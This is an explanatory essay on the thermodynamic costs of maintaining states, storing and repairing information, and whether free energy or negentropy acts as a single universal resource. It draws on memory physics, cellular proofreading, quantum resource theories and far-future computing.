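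In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) argues that existing measures don't separate useful knowledge from mere order. His measure divides the useful information a system gains by the work it dissipates. In his example, three agents each receive one useful bit and one useless bit. On a scale where Landauer's limit is 1, an agent that learns the useful bit scores 0.0625, an agent that memorizes every combination scores 0.0417, and an agent that learns only the useless bit scores zero. These scores illustrate the definition but don't test it, because they rest on an assumed number of erasures for each agent.

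Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent produces per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The limits on agents that he derives from this depend on his assumptions about how physical systems encode information. By his definition, an agent that reached its goal reversibly would have no upper limit on its intelligence, even if it took a thousand years. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) instead starts from a weighted average of success on chosen tasks and derives a minimum power from the number of irreversible operations. That minimum applies to a particular way of doing the tasks, and a more reversible program would have a lower one.

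Other measures compare real systems without reference to physical limits. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides the accuracy of AI models that run on local hardware by the power or energy they use. Accuracy per joule improved 18-fold across the systems compared. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 5.9.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) rates AI systems by the dollar value of their work minus what they cost to run. Two of them, GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, cost nearly the same and take nearly the same time. GLM 5.2 produces more net value per dollar and per hour, but GPT-OSS 120B produces more per megajoule. Which one is more efficient depends on whether the buyer is short of money, time or energy.

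## Does keeping something as it is cost free energy?

Some goals are to keep something as it is. An owner may want a diamond to stay a diamond, a librarian may want old records to stay readable, and nearly everyone wants to stay alive. The free energy this takes depends on what keeps the thing as it is. A diamond or a magnetized spot on a hard disk needs no power supply because an energy barrier hinders change. But a cold room starts to warm up when the power fails, a computer's working memory starts to lose its data within seconds, and a living cell breaks down once it runs out of fuel.

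### Barriers and lifetimes

At ordinary pressure, graphite has slightly less free energy than diamond, so a diamond could release free energy by turning into graphite. Strong bonds between its atoms would have to break first, and at room temperature thermal motion practically never concentrates enough energy in one place to break them.

A memory bit can last for the same reason. If a barrier of height E separates its two states, random thermal kicks carry it over the barrier after an average time of

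t = t₀ exp(E/kT),

where t₀ is roughly the time between attempts. The table takes t₀ as one nanosecond, a typical value for a tiny magnet.

| Barrier | Average lifetime of a bit | Errors in a billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kT | half a second | 2 billion a second |
| 40 kT | 7 years | 4 a second |
| 60 kT | 4 billion years | one every 4 years |

Other memories have a very different t₀. The glass bead that Bérut and colleagues used to test Landauer's limit crossed a barrier of about 8 kT once every 50 minutes, so its t₀ was about a second.

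Temperature matters almost as much as the barrier. A bit that lasts 7 years at 300 kelvin lasts about ten weeks at 330 kelvin and more than 600 years at 270 kelvin.

While the barrier holds, the bit dissipates nothing. The surroundings keep jostling it, but on average it gives back as much energy as it receives. Building the barrier may take work, but only once. If the bit eventually escapes, its owner loses at most the free energy of one blank bit, kT ln 2.

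### Tunnelling through the barrier

By this formula, cooling could make a memory last as long as anyone liked. But quantum mechanics also lets a particle pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, which physicists call tunnelling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper about computing in the distant future, give approximate probabilities for both kinds of error:

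over the barrier: exp(−E/kT)

through the barrier: exp(−2r√(2mE)/ħ)

Here m is the mass of the part that moves, r is the size of the bit, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The expression for tunnelling doesn't include temperature, so cooling the bit doesn't reduce tunnelling, but a heavier moving part or a wider barrier does.

If a barrier is 40 kT high at 300 kelvin and one nanometre wide, an electron has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of tunnelling through it at each attempt. That is trillions of times its chance of going over the top. Widening the barrier to five nanometres cuts the chance of tunnelling to about 2 in 10²³. For a carbon atom, the chance is less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ even at one nanometre.

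Sandberg and colleagues also give the lowest barrier that any computation could use, approximately

kT ln 2 + ħ²(ln 2)²/(8mr²).

At a barrier of kT ln 2, half of attempts to go over the top succeed. The other term is the barrier at which half of attempts to tunnel through succeed. A bit this fragile lasts only an attempt or two, so long-term storage needs a far higher barrier.

No barrier lasts for ever. Sandberg and colleagues cite the physicist Freeman Dyson's point that solid matter behaves like a liquid over about 10⁶⁵ years, and conclude that even the best-built memory will need repair, though very rarely.

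### Repairing a billion bits

In a memory of a billion bits behind 40 kT barriers, about four bits flip every second. If the data include some redundancy, a controller can find the errors by checking whether groups of bits are still consistent with each other. Recording where each error is takes 30 bits, which the controller has to erase after flipping the bit back. That comes to about 120 bits a second, and erasing them at Landauer's limit takes about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts at 300 kelvin, or a billionth of a joule over 80 years.

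Checking less often reduces even this. A controller that checks once a day finds about 370,000 errors at once and doesn't have to record the order in which they happened, so it needs only about 13 bits per error, or 55 bits a second. But to locate so many errors, it needs at least half a per cent of the memory to be redundant. Raising the barriers to 60 kT would save much more, since there would be almost nothing to repair.

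Real working memory uses far more power. In DRAM, the usual kind, each bit is a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep reading and rewriting every bit. Micron's *TwinDie™ 1.35V DDR3L-RS SDRAM* (2012), the data sheet for a chip of 8.6 billion bits, lists a typical current of 7 milliamps at room temperature when the chip is only refreshing its bits. At 1.35 volts, that is about 1.1 milliwatts per billion bits, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ times the power needed to repair the memory with 40 kT barriers. At 95 °C, the chip draws four times as much current.

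Most of that gap exists because engineers chose leaky capacitors, which are small and fast. A hard disk holds its data with the power off. Some of the refreshing is a safety margin. The standard interval between refreshes is 64 milliseconds, but tests on 24 chips in *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) found no errors at room temperature until the interval reached one second. Refresh power is inversely proportional to the interval, according to *On the Optimal Refresh Power Allocation for Energy-Efficient Memories* (2019), so refreshing those chips every half-second would have cut their refresh power to about an eighth. Manufacturers keep the margin for hot conditions and for the weakest cells.

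Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017), in *Cost of remembering a bit of information*, looked at refreshing a bit before it makes an error. A particle that starts near the middle of its well gradually spreads out, and it sometimes leaks into the other well. Refreshing squeezes it back, which takes work of at least

kT ln(width before squeezing / width after squeezing).

The team measured this work by using a magnet to narrow the range of the thermal motion of a springboard a fifth of a millimetre long. The more slowly they narrowed it, the closer the work came to the minimum.

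In theory, the total work over a fixed period can be arbitrarily small, for example if each refresh leaves the particle almost as spread out as it would be without refreshing. But then the barrier preserves the bit and refreshing does almost nothing. In practice, friction and the time each refresh takes keep the work above zero.

Chiuchiù and colleagues also found that refreshing must eventually fail, because the uncertainty principle limits how tightly a particle can be confined. For one micromechanical memory, they calculated a maximum of about 2 years if the chance of error must stay below one in a million, or 200 years for one in ten thousand. Their model has no error correction, so a memory with redundant bits could last longer.

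### Holding a system away from equilibrium

Suppose a cold store at −20 °C stands in a warehouse at 20 °C, and 100 watts of heat leak in through its walls. An ideal refrigerator needs 100 × (293/253 − 1), or about 16 watts, to pump the heat back out. If the refrigerator stopped, the store would begin to lose free energy at the same rate. Halving the leak with better insulation would halve both figures.

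Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, proved a general version of this for small systems that jump at random between states. At a single temperature, a controller has to supply work at least as fast as the system would start to lose free energy if the control stopped. Suppose a bit has two states of equal energy, flips by itself at an average rate γ, and has to spend a fraction p of its time in the right state. Then

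power ≥ kT × γ(2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)].

If the bit flips once a second, keeping it right 99.9 per cent of the time takes at least 6.9 kT a second. Keeping it right 99.9999 per cent of the time takes at least 13.8 kT a second, so making errors a thousand times rarer only doubles the minimum power. Raising the barrier by 6.9 kT is far more effective, because it makes flips a thousand times rarer and so cuts the minimum power a thousandfold.

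The proof assumes that the system's jumps don't depend on its past, and that it would settle into equilibrium if left alone. It also assumes that the controller can add new, powered transitions but cannot change the energies of the states or stop the natural transitions. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a controller able to change the energies could do so once, making the desired condition the equilibrium, and then maintain it without using free energy.

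They apply the result to a protein that a cell keeps within a region a thousandth of a millimetre across, without a membrane or an attraction to hold it there. For a small protein that drifts quickly, the cell must use at least about 100 molecules of ATP, its main fuel, per second. This is between 1 and 100 times the heat that growing microbes release per protein, so it would be a serious drain on a cell's energy. A membrane that the protein could not cross would confine it without a continuous supply of energy.

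*Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extends the bound to other kinds of control, including a separate feedback device, provided that the device does not alter the system's natural transition rates and never changes state at the same time as the system. If the controller can put the system in extra, inactive states, the minimum dissipation falls in proportion to the time the system spends there, but the system also performs its function proportionally less. In a chemical mixture, changing only the total number of molecules can in principle be done without dissipation. The unavoidable dissipation comes from keeping the mix different from the equilibrium mix for that number.

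A controller that relies on feedback also needs a steady supply of information. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) proved in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* that the controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the control stopped. This bound is a continuous counterpart of Touchette and Lloyd's limit on what observation can add to a single action. For the flipping bit, the minimum is γ(2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)] nats a second, which is the expression for power without the factor kT.

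If the bit flips by itself once a second and has to be right 70 per cent of the time, the controller needs at least half a bit of information a second. The controller that needs the least information flips a wrong bit back at an average rate of 2.3 times a second, but it also flips a right bit at an average rate of 0.43 times a second. A controller that never flipped a right bit would need more information to keep the bit right 70 per cent of the time.

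Leighton and colleagues assume that the system's natural changes depend only on its present state and that the controlled system has reached a steady state. Their result is a limit on information rather than energy. It becomes a limit on heat, kT per nat, only if the controller's actions depend solely on its own internal state.

Redundancy cannot eliminate a memory's need for power if the noise never stops. *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise* (Tanabe, 2026) analyses a memory whose bits flip at a rate that nothing can reduce, while a repair mechanism of limited speed flips them back. If repair is ten times as fast as the noise, each physical bit can reliably store at most 0.59 bits of data. Each stored bit creates at least 2.8k of entropy in the average time between flips of a physical bit, regardless of the amount of redundancy or the speed of repair. If each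 physical bit flips once every 7 years on average, as it would behind a 40 kT barrier, a billion stored bits need at least 5 × 10⁻²⁰ watts. This excludes the energy used to identify the wrong bits. Tanabe stresses that the limit doesn't apply to passive memories, whose barriers suppress the noise.

### Proofreading in cells

Cells cannot keep all their molecules behind high energy barriers, because they need some of them to react. They also have to copy their genes every time they divide, and each copy can introduce errors.

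An enzyme that copies DNA has to pick the right building block from several similar ones. If the right one binds more strongly by a free energy of Δ, the ratio of wrong to right choices at equilibrium is exp(−Δ/kT), and waiting longer doesn't lower this ratio. It is one in a hundred if Δ is 4.6 kT.

In the mid-1970s, John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio independently proposed a way for cells to make fewer errors, now called kinetic proofreading. *Cramer-Rao Inequality Generalizes the Equilibrium Energy Fluctuation-Response Relation to Nonequilibrium Steady States* (2026) describes a simple model with five states, in which the enzyme is empty or holds a right or wrong molecule in either its original or activated form. ATP drives the molecule into the activated form, where it has another chance to fall off before the reaction is complete. Wrong molecules fall off more often at both stages, so in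 the ideal case the error rate is squared, from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

The second check works only because ATP makes the process run mostly one way. Without a supply of free energy, molecules would enter and leave the activated form in balance, and the error rate would go back to one in a hundred. The enzyme also uses ATP on every molecule that falls off at the second check, including some correct ones.

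DNA-copying enzymes make about one error per billion units copied, according to *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026). At that rate, copying the three billion units of a human genome introduces about three errors, compared with 30 million at an error rate of one in a hundred.

*Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* (2025) explains that the minimum free energy needed for a given accuracy falls when there are more proofreading stages and when each stage is better at distinguishing right molecules from wrong ones. But extra stages take time. Ribosomes, whose error rate would exceed 5 per cent without proofreading, run close to their top speed and make about ten times as many errors as the minimum they could achieve. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* calculates that changing the barriers between an enzyme's states can improve speed, accuracy and energy use together,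 up to a limit that real proofreading systems have nearly reached.

### Decay, disasters and rivals

Someone who wants a diamond in a vault to still exist in a hundred years can leave it alone. This comes closer than any computation to refuting the claim that achieving a goal always uses up free energy. Melting ice in a warm room also takes no work, but the melting dissipates free energy, whereas the diamond dissipates almost none. A defender of the claim could point to the tiny chance that some of the diamond's atoms rearrange, or to the free energy the owner used in deciding to do nothing, but neither would give the owner much reason to acquire more free energy.

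Large collections need little more free energy. An archive of 10²¹ bits behind 60 kT barriers would have about 9,000 errors a second, and repairing them at Landauer's limit would take about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Real equipment would use far more, but better equipment could use less. A living body is harder to maintain because it has to keep reacting and moving, which dissipates free energy however well the body protects its genes.

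These calculations assume that ordinary thermal noise is the only threat. In a fire at 1,000 kelvin, a barrier that was 60 kT high at room temperature is 18 kT, and the average lifetime of a bit drops from 4 billion years to less than a tenth of a second. The owner can guard against fires by keeping copies in different places. If each of ten copies has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed before anyone can replace it, and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in 10²⁰.

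A rival who wants to destroy the archive will look for all ten copies, so the losses of the copies are no longer independent. The free energy needed for defence depends on what the attacker can bring, so there is no formula for it like those for noise. A steel door that keeps out a burglar with a crowbar may not keep out one with a cutting torch. An agent that only wants to keep what it has may therefore want much more free energy than maintenance requires.

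## Is there one thermodynamic currency or several?

An archive owner who stockpiles free energy against unknown attackers is counting on being able to convert it into whatever the defence needs, such as steel, sensors or extra copies. Compressed air, raised weights and blank memory convert into one another at known rates when a heat bath fixes the temperature. But the claim that free energy or negentropy is a single currency is broader, covering every physical resource, including single molecules and things that have nothing to do with heat.

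*Currencies in resource theories* (Krämer and del Rio, 2016) sets out the conditions for a physical currency. A single number must rank amounts of the currency, so that a larger amount can always be converted into a smaller one but never the reverse. Enough of the currency must be convertible into any of the other resources being considered, and each of those resources must be convertible into some amount of the currency, even if that amount is zero. A currency is also fair if the amount needed for a change doesn't depend on how much is already held.

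Every resource then has a cost, the least currency needed to make it, and a yield, the most currency that can be obtained from it. The cost can't be lower than the yield, or repeatedly making the resource and converting it back would produce unlimited currency. Krämer and del Rio call a currency tight if the two are equal for every resource under consideration. One number per resource then determines which exchanges are possible. The claim about free energy needs a tight currency. Work is one in ordinary thermodynamics, assuming every change can be carried out reversibly, but most quantum resource theories have no known currency that is tight for all the resources they cover.

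### What counts as free

Physicists test such claims with resource theories. They specify which states an agent can prepare freely and which operations it can perform freely, then work out which states can be converted into which others. Any state the agent can't prepare freely is a resource. Ng and Woods (2018), in *Resource theory of quantum thermodynamics*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who work in distant laboratories and can do anything to their own particles but can communicate only by phone or email. They can't create entanglement, a quantum correlation between separated particles, so any entangled particles they already share are valuable.

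In thermodynamics the free moves are called thermal operations. An agent may bring in any system that is already in equilibrium at the bath's temperature, apply any reversible process that conserves total energy exactly, and discard parts. No other state can be free, because an unlimited supply of it would make every change possible, as Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2013) explain in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics*. Work isn't free either, so an agent that uses a battery has to count it as part of the system. These rules let the agent control every molecule of the bath, which is far more than any real machine can do.

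The agent may also borrow a catalyst, a device that makes a change possible and ends in the state it started in. Lipka-Bartosik, Wilming and Ng (2024), in *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory*, compare it to the spare rod in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. Moving a stack of discs from one rod to another requires a third rod, which is empty both before and after.

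A catalyst can do the same for a system with four states of equal energy. Thermal operations can only shuffle such states at random, which evens out their probabilities. Shuffling can turn one set of probabilities into another exactly when, with each set sorted from largest to smallest, the starting set's running total is at least as large at every point. So (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) can't become (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), because after two entries the totals are 0.75 and 0.8. If the agent borrows a two-state catalyst with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the combined system meets the condition and the catalyst comes back unchanged. The numbers come from Jonathan and Plenio's 1999 paper on entanglement, which Datta, Kondra and colleagues (2022) review in *Catalysis of entanglement and other quantum resources*.

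### A family of second laws

Brandão and colleagues found the rule for what a catalyst can do when the system has no quantum superpositions of different energies. They define a free energy for every number α from zero upwards:

F_α = [kT/(α − 1)] ln Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α) − kT ln Z.

Here pᵢ is the probability of state i, qᵢ is its probability in equilibrium at temperature T, and Z is a constant that depends on the energy levels. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Helmholtz free energy. With a suitable catalyst, an agent can make a change as accurately as it likes if and only if none of these free energies would rise.

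When all the states have the same energy U, the formula simplifies to F_α = U − TS_α, where S_α is a Rényi entropy, equal in bits to log₂(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α). The rule then becomes that no Rényi entropy may fall. S_α depends mostly on the number of possible states when α is small, and mostly on the probability of the most likely state when α is large.

Suppose a system has four states of equal energy, with probabilities (½, ½, 0, 0). Can these change to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)?

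| α | What the entropy depends on | Half-and-half state (bits) | Lopsided state (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | How many states are possible | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Ordinary entropy | 1 | 1.36 |
| 2 | The chance that two copies match | 1 | 0.94 |
| ∞ | The likeliest state (min-entropy) | 1 | 0.51 |

Ordinary entropy rises from 1 to 1.36 bits, so the usual second law allows the change. But the min-entropy falls from 1 to 0.51 bits, so the change is impossible. Random shuffling can't raise the probability of the most likely state, which would have to go from 0.5 to 0.7 here. A catalyst doesn't help, because it multiplies both probabilities by the probability of its own most likely state.

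The opposite change is also impossible, because it would lower ordinary entropy. A single number ranks any two states, so a law based on one number would allow a change in at least one direction. Neither direction is possible here, so no single number can decide every exchange between small systems. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022) proved in *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* that no finite set of entropy-like functions is sufficient without catalysts either, once a system has enough states.

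Work can still produce the lopsided state, but doing so reliably takes 1.49 bits' worth of work, while the state has only 0.64 bits of ordinary negentropy relative to equilibrium. An agent can't reliably extract any work from it, because the system could be in any of its four states. An agent that accepts failure one time in ten can extract 0.42 bits. The half-and-half state takes one bit to make and yields one bit. An agent that has it and wants the lopsided state must add 0.49 bits of work, about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. So work can serve as a currency for single small systems, but making a state can take more work than the state yields, and the ordinary free energy lies somewhere between the two amounts.

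### Why large systems obey one law

The gap closes when there are many independent copies. Of a thousand lopsided systems, about 700 will be in their most likely state, and nearly all the probability is spread over roughly 2¹³⁵⁷ arrangements with similar odds. If N arrangements are equally likely, every Rényi entropy equals log N, so all the laws agree once one ignores the very unlikely arrangements. In large numbers, an agent can convert every thousand half-and-half systems into about 1,550 lopsided ones, or convert them back.

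The loss in such conversions grows more slowly than the number of copies, typically as the square root of that number. For the roughly 10²² molecules in a litre of air, this would be a loss of about one part in 10¹¹. The extra laws therefore matter for a molecular machine in a cell but hardly at all for something as large as a bridge.

This depends on the copies being independent. If a separate coin toss decides whether each of a thousand batteries is full or flat, their owner can count on nearly 500 full ones. If a single toss decides for all of them, the average is still 500, but the owner can't count on having any. Brandão and colleagues therefore warn that the extra laws also apply to large systems with long-range interactions, which obey the ordinary law only on average.

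### Catalysts that come back different

No real catalyst returns to exactly its starting state, and Brandão and colleagues found that the second laws that apply depend on how large an error one tolerates. If a little work would repair the catalyst, the whole family of laws applies. If the tolerated error is larger but shrinks in proportion as the catalyst grows, only the ordinary second law applies. If the tolerated error is fixed, however small, and the catalyst can be arbitrarily large, every change becomes possible, including moving heat from a cold body to a hot one without work.

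Physicists call this last case embezzling. The agent takes work from a catalyst so large that its state barely changes, although restoring that state would take a substantial amount of work. Günhan, Pusuluk and colleagues (2026) note in *Catalytic quantum thermodynamics beyond additivity and reduced-state monotones* that real limits return once the catalyst has a maximum size or a finite average energy. They also derive versions of the second laws that show how the catalyst's distance from equilibrium affects what it can do when it is returned slightly changed.

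A catalyst can also return in exactly its original state but correlated with the system it acted on. It can then be reused on other systems, but not on the same one. Müller (2017), in *Correlating thermal machines and the second law at the nanoscale*, proved that ordinary free energy alone determines which changes such catalysts can bring about. The change from the half-and-half state to the lopsided one becomes possible because ordinary entropy rises and the number of possible states doesn't fall.

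Müller also calculated how much work such a catalyst can save. In his example, an agent wants to heat a two-level system from equilibrium, where the levels have probabilities ⅔ and ⅓, until both probabilities are ½. The ordinary free energy rises by 0.06 kT, but the agent needs at least 0.41 kT of work with a catalyst that must stay uncorrelated with the system. If the catalyst may become correlated with the system, one with two states cuts this to about 0.26 kT, and larger ones can bring it as close to 0.06 kT as the agent likes.

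The saving depends on allowing correlations to form. Müller and Pastena (2015), in *A generalization of majorization that characterizes Shannon entropy*, had already proved a similar result for three auxiliary systems that become correlated with one another, and they describe the independence of those systems as the resource that the change uses up. *Axiomatic characterization of the quantum relative entropy and free energy* (2017) likewise attributes the special role of free energy to disregarding correlations. Both Müller and *Quantum thermodynamics of correlated-catalytic state conversion at small-scale* (2020) found that the correlation can be as weak as the agent likes. In general, though, it can't be zero.

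These catalysts also have to be tailored to the starting state, the target and the correlation the agent will tolerate. In one of Müller's examples, part of the catalyst for a three-state system has about 10³⁰ states. Extracting work from a state is also harder than using work to create one. To extract work without any fluctuation, Müller had to add a second device that absorbs a special kind of entropy and fails after enough cycles. He left open whether an agent can do without it.

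For catalysts of limited size, Günhan and colleagues constructed two changes that have the same final state of the system, the same final state of the catalyst and the same total correlation between them, yet only one of them is possible. A law based only on those quantities therefore can't be complete. *Recovery of the second law in fully quantum thermodynamics* (2025) addresses systems in superpositions of different energies, which earlier proofs of the single law had left out.

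*Entropic measures of quantum information*, a review from November 2026, still describes two regimes. It uses the whole Rényi family for catalysts that must be returned uncorrelated and a single quantity for the rest. So small systems have a single currency only if the agent can have a catalyst of any size made for each job and never minds the correlations the catalyst leaves behind.

### One number for each kind of resource

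Free energy also measures how easily one can tell a state from equilibrium. Suppose someone receives n copies of the four-state system, either all lopsided or all in equilibrium, and has to say which. If they keep the chance of missing the lopsided state below some fixed level, the chance of mistaking equilibrium for it can shrink as fast as roughly 2^(−0.64n), where 0.64 is the lopsided state's negentropy in bits. Statisticians call this kind of result Stein's lemma.

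In 2008 physicists proposed a generalized quantum Stein's lemma, in which the alternative hypothesis could be any free state of a resource theory. The lemma would have given entanglement and many other quantum resources their own second laws, but in 2023 researchers found a gap in the proof. *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (Hayashi and Yamasaki, 2024) proved the lemma by another route and with fewer assumptions. The lemma assigns each state a number R, and n copies of a state with R₁ can become about nR₁/R₂ copies of a state with R₂, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

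For this result, Hayashi and Yamasaki count as free any operation that creates almost no resource from free states, and they acknowledge that there may be no known way to carry out some of these operations. Two parties limited to local operations and classical communication can still permanently lose entanglement when they convert it. The proof also covers only systems with finitely many levels and theories in which any random mixture of free states is free.

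The theorem supports the idea that each resource has one measure, but it doesn't make free energy the measure of all of them. R is a different quantity for entanglement than for departures from thermal equilibrium, and the theorem gives no exchange rate between the two. What someone can make with free energy also depends on what they are able to do. For example, Alice and Bob can't make entanglement over the phone however much free energy they have, but if they can send each other particles, they can make as much as they have the energy for.

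### Erasing a bit with spin

Energy is one of several conserved quantities, and an agent can sometimes use another in its place. Vaccaro and Barnett's *Information erasure without an energy cost* (2010) showed how to erase a random bit using angular momentum. The memory is a particle whose spin points down for 0 or up for 1. There is no magnetic field, so both directions have the same energy. The agent also has a reservoir of similar spins, most of which point down, and a supply of spare spins that all point down.

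Suppose 20 per cent of the reservoir's spins point up. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It lets the memory exchange spin with the reservoir, which reduces the memory's chance of pointing up from 50 to 20 per cent.
2. It takes a spare spin and flips it up if the memory points up. The pair now points either all down or all up.
3. It lets the pair exchange spin with the reservoir, but only two units at a time. Two upward spins are much rarer in the reservoir than one, so the chance that the pair points up falls to 6 per cent.
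4. It adds another spare spin and repeats the process with three units, then four, and so on.

The chance that the spins point up soon approaches zero. The memory then reads 0, and the spare spins all point down again, ready for reuse. Together, the flips take an average of 0.28ħ of angular momentum from outside, where ħ is the natural unit of angular momentum. The reservoir gains an average of 0.78ħ, including 0.5ħ from the memory, but no energy is transferred.

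The minimum here is (ln 2)/γ, where γ = (1/ħ) ln[(1 − a)/a] and a is the fraction of the reservoir's spins that point up. It is 0.5ħ when a fifth of the spins point up and 1.7ħ when two-fifths do. A more disordered reservoir therefore raises the minimum, as a hotter bath does in Landauer's case. Croucher and Vaccaro (2021), in *Thermodynamics of memory erasure via a spin reservoir*, later separated the spin equivalent of work from the spin equivalent of heat. They found that the minimum applies only to the heat-like part, which explains how the agent can supply just 0.28ħ.

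Real spins would need some energy, because a stray magnetic field gives the up and down states slightly different energies. Vaccaro and Barnett argue that this energy can in principle be far below kT ln 2 if the agent finishes before the spins reach thermal equilibrium with their surroundings. They concede that such a device would take considerable effort to build.

Their method shows that energy itself can't be the universal currency, but it is a much weaker objection to negentropy. The memory loses one bit of entropy, so the reservoir must gain at least one bit, and in this example it gains 1.56. In equilibrium, spins with no preferred direction would be half up and half down. A reservoir with only a fifth of them up has 0.28 bits of negentropy per spin, and erasing the memory uses some of this. As with the compressed air behind the piston, the reservoir's energy U stays the same while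 its entropy S rises, so even the ordinary free energy U − TS falls by at least kT ln 2.

These spins can also serve as fuel, because a Maxwell's demon that keeps its records in them could turn heat from a single bath into work and then clear its memory using the spin reservoir. Kelvin's version of the second law seems to forbid this. Vaccaro and Barnett reply that Kelvin was considering only heat baths, and they propose a broader law under which nobody can obtain work by reducing the total entropy of the system. The demon obeys this law because the spins gain at least as much entropy as the heat bath loses.

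Barnett and Vaccaro (2013), in *Beyond Landauer erasure*, extended the result to any set of independent conserved quantities. For a reversible erasure of one random bit, the changes in the reservoir satisfy

λ₁ΔV₁ + λ₂ΔV₂ + … = ln 2,

where each ΔV is the increase in one quantity and each λ is its exchange rate with entropy. For energy, λ is 1/kT, which gives Landauer's limit. With the reservoir above, an agent could in principle pay half the price as 0.35 kT of energy and the other half as 0.25ħ of spin. Energy, they write, "does not have a special place among conserved quantities". Entropy does, because every payment has to convert into it.

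### What negentropy cannot supply

A common unit of entropy doesn't make the quantities interchangeable. The ordered spins can help lift a weight only if a heat bath supplies the energy, since negentropy can direct energy but can't create it. It can't create momentum, angular momentum or electric charge either. As Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues explain, an agent can change a conserved quantity in one place only by using another system that stores or supplies it.

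Suppose an agent in a sealed laboratory wants to give a metal sphere a positive charge. It can use free energy to pump electrons from the sphere onto a nearby plate. But to charge the whole laboratory, a battery inside is not enough, and the agent has to send electrons out through the wall. A satellite has the same problem with rotation. It can stop turning by spinning up an internal wheel, but to get rid of the angular momentum it has to eject mass or push against something outside, such as the Earth's magnetic field.

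Few goals require a particular total charge or spin, so an agent can usually leave the opposite charge or spin somewhere else. Matter is a more serious constraint. Free energy can in principle turn one chemical element into another, but no known process changes the number of protons and neutrons minus the number of their antiparticles. An agent with energy but no raw materials would have to create matter and antimatter in equal amounts, which takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules for each kilogram of matter. That is about 27 billion times the minimum energy needed to extract a kilogram of iron from its ore. Free energy can't replace ore in practice, so an agent with plenty of energy and no ore is close to a counterexample to the idea of a single currency.

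Timing is also a separate resource. Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues point out that creating something that changes with time requires access to something that already does, such as a clock. A charged battery with an exactly definite energy holds plenty of free energy, but it doesn't change with time, so thermal operations alone can't turn it into a clock. An agent that already has a clock needs free energy to keep it going, because each tick brings the clock closer to equilibrium.

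More free energy can sometimes make a machine faster, since the machine can lose more of it to friction. But no amount of free energy can make a signal travel faster than light. An agent that sends a question to someone four light-years away will wait at least eight years for the answer.

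## Is energy or negentropy the scarce thing, and does it go further if one waits?

Waiting can also change how much computation a store of free energy can support. At Landauer's limit, a joule of work erases 3.5 × 10²⁰ random bits at 300 kelvin and a hundred times as many at 3 kelvin. Deep space is already at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and it cools as the universe expands. An agent that wants to compute as much as possible might therefore save its energy for a trillion years. Whether that makes sense depends on whether the agent is short of energy or of negentropy.

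### A black hole as a refrigerator

The argument began in December 1997 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about far-future technology. Wei Dai (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, suggested that advanced civilizations would cool their computers with black holes. A large radiator in deep space can cool a computer to the temperature of the background radiation, where erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. Black holes are much colder. They emit faint Hawking radiation, whose temperature is lower for heavier holes. Dai estimated about 10⁻⁸ kelvin for a hole with the Sun's mass, at which erasing a bit would take about 10⁻³¹ joules. (The temperature is nearer 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin.) A computer in orbit could point its radiators at the hole and insulate its other side.

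Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the best-known case for waiting, welcomed the idea the next day. Hanson called it confused. He wrote that erasing a bit takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature, and that "Negentropy is the real resource; not free energy." A few days later he supported this with a thought experiment. If erasing bits took fewer resources in the cold, someone could erase them in a cold place, randomize them again in a hot one, and gain free energy each time.

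Dai replied that this cycle is just a heat engine. It breaks no physical law, because it warms the cold place and cools the hot one until their temperatures are equal. Hanson agreed and added that anyone who can erase bits in the cold could do equally well by erasing them in the heat and running a heat engine between the two places.

He was right. Erasing a bit in a computer at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An ideal engine between the computer and a bath at 3 kelvin turns 99 per cent of that heat back into work, so the net work used is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, the same as for a computer at 3 kelvin. The minimum therefore depends on the temperature of the coldest bath within reach, whatever the temperature of the computer. Dai had accepted this by January 1998.

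Dai had also pointed out that free energy is a resource, which Hanson's slogan leaves out. Someone with free energy F and a heat bath at temperature T can obtain at most F/T of negentropy, so the same free energy can provide more negentropy when T is low. In the same message, Dai concluded that if cosmic expansion continues, patient civilizations would do better to save their mass and energy until the universe is cooler.

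### The aestivation hypothesis

Twenty years later, Sandberg and colleagues used this idea to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens even though the universe has had so much time to produce them. They suggested that the aliens are aestivating, or lying dormant, as some animals do during hot summers.

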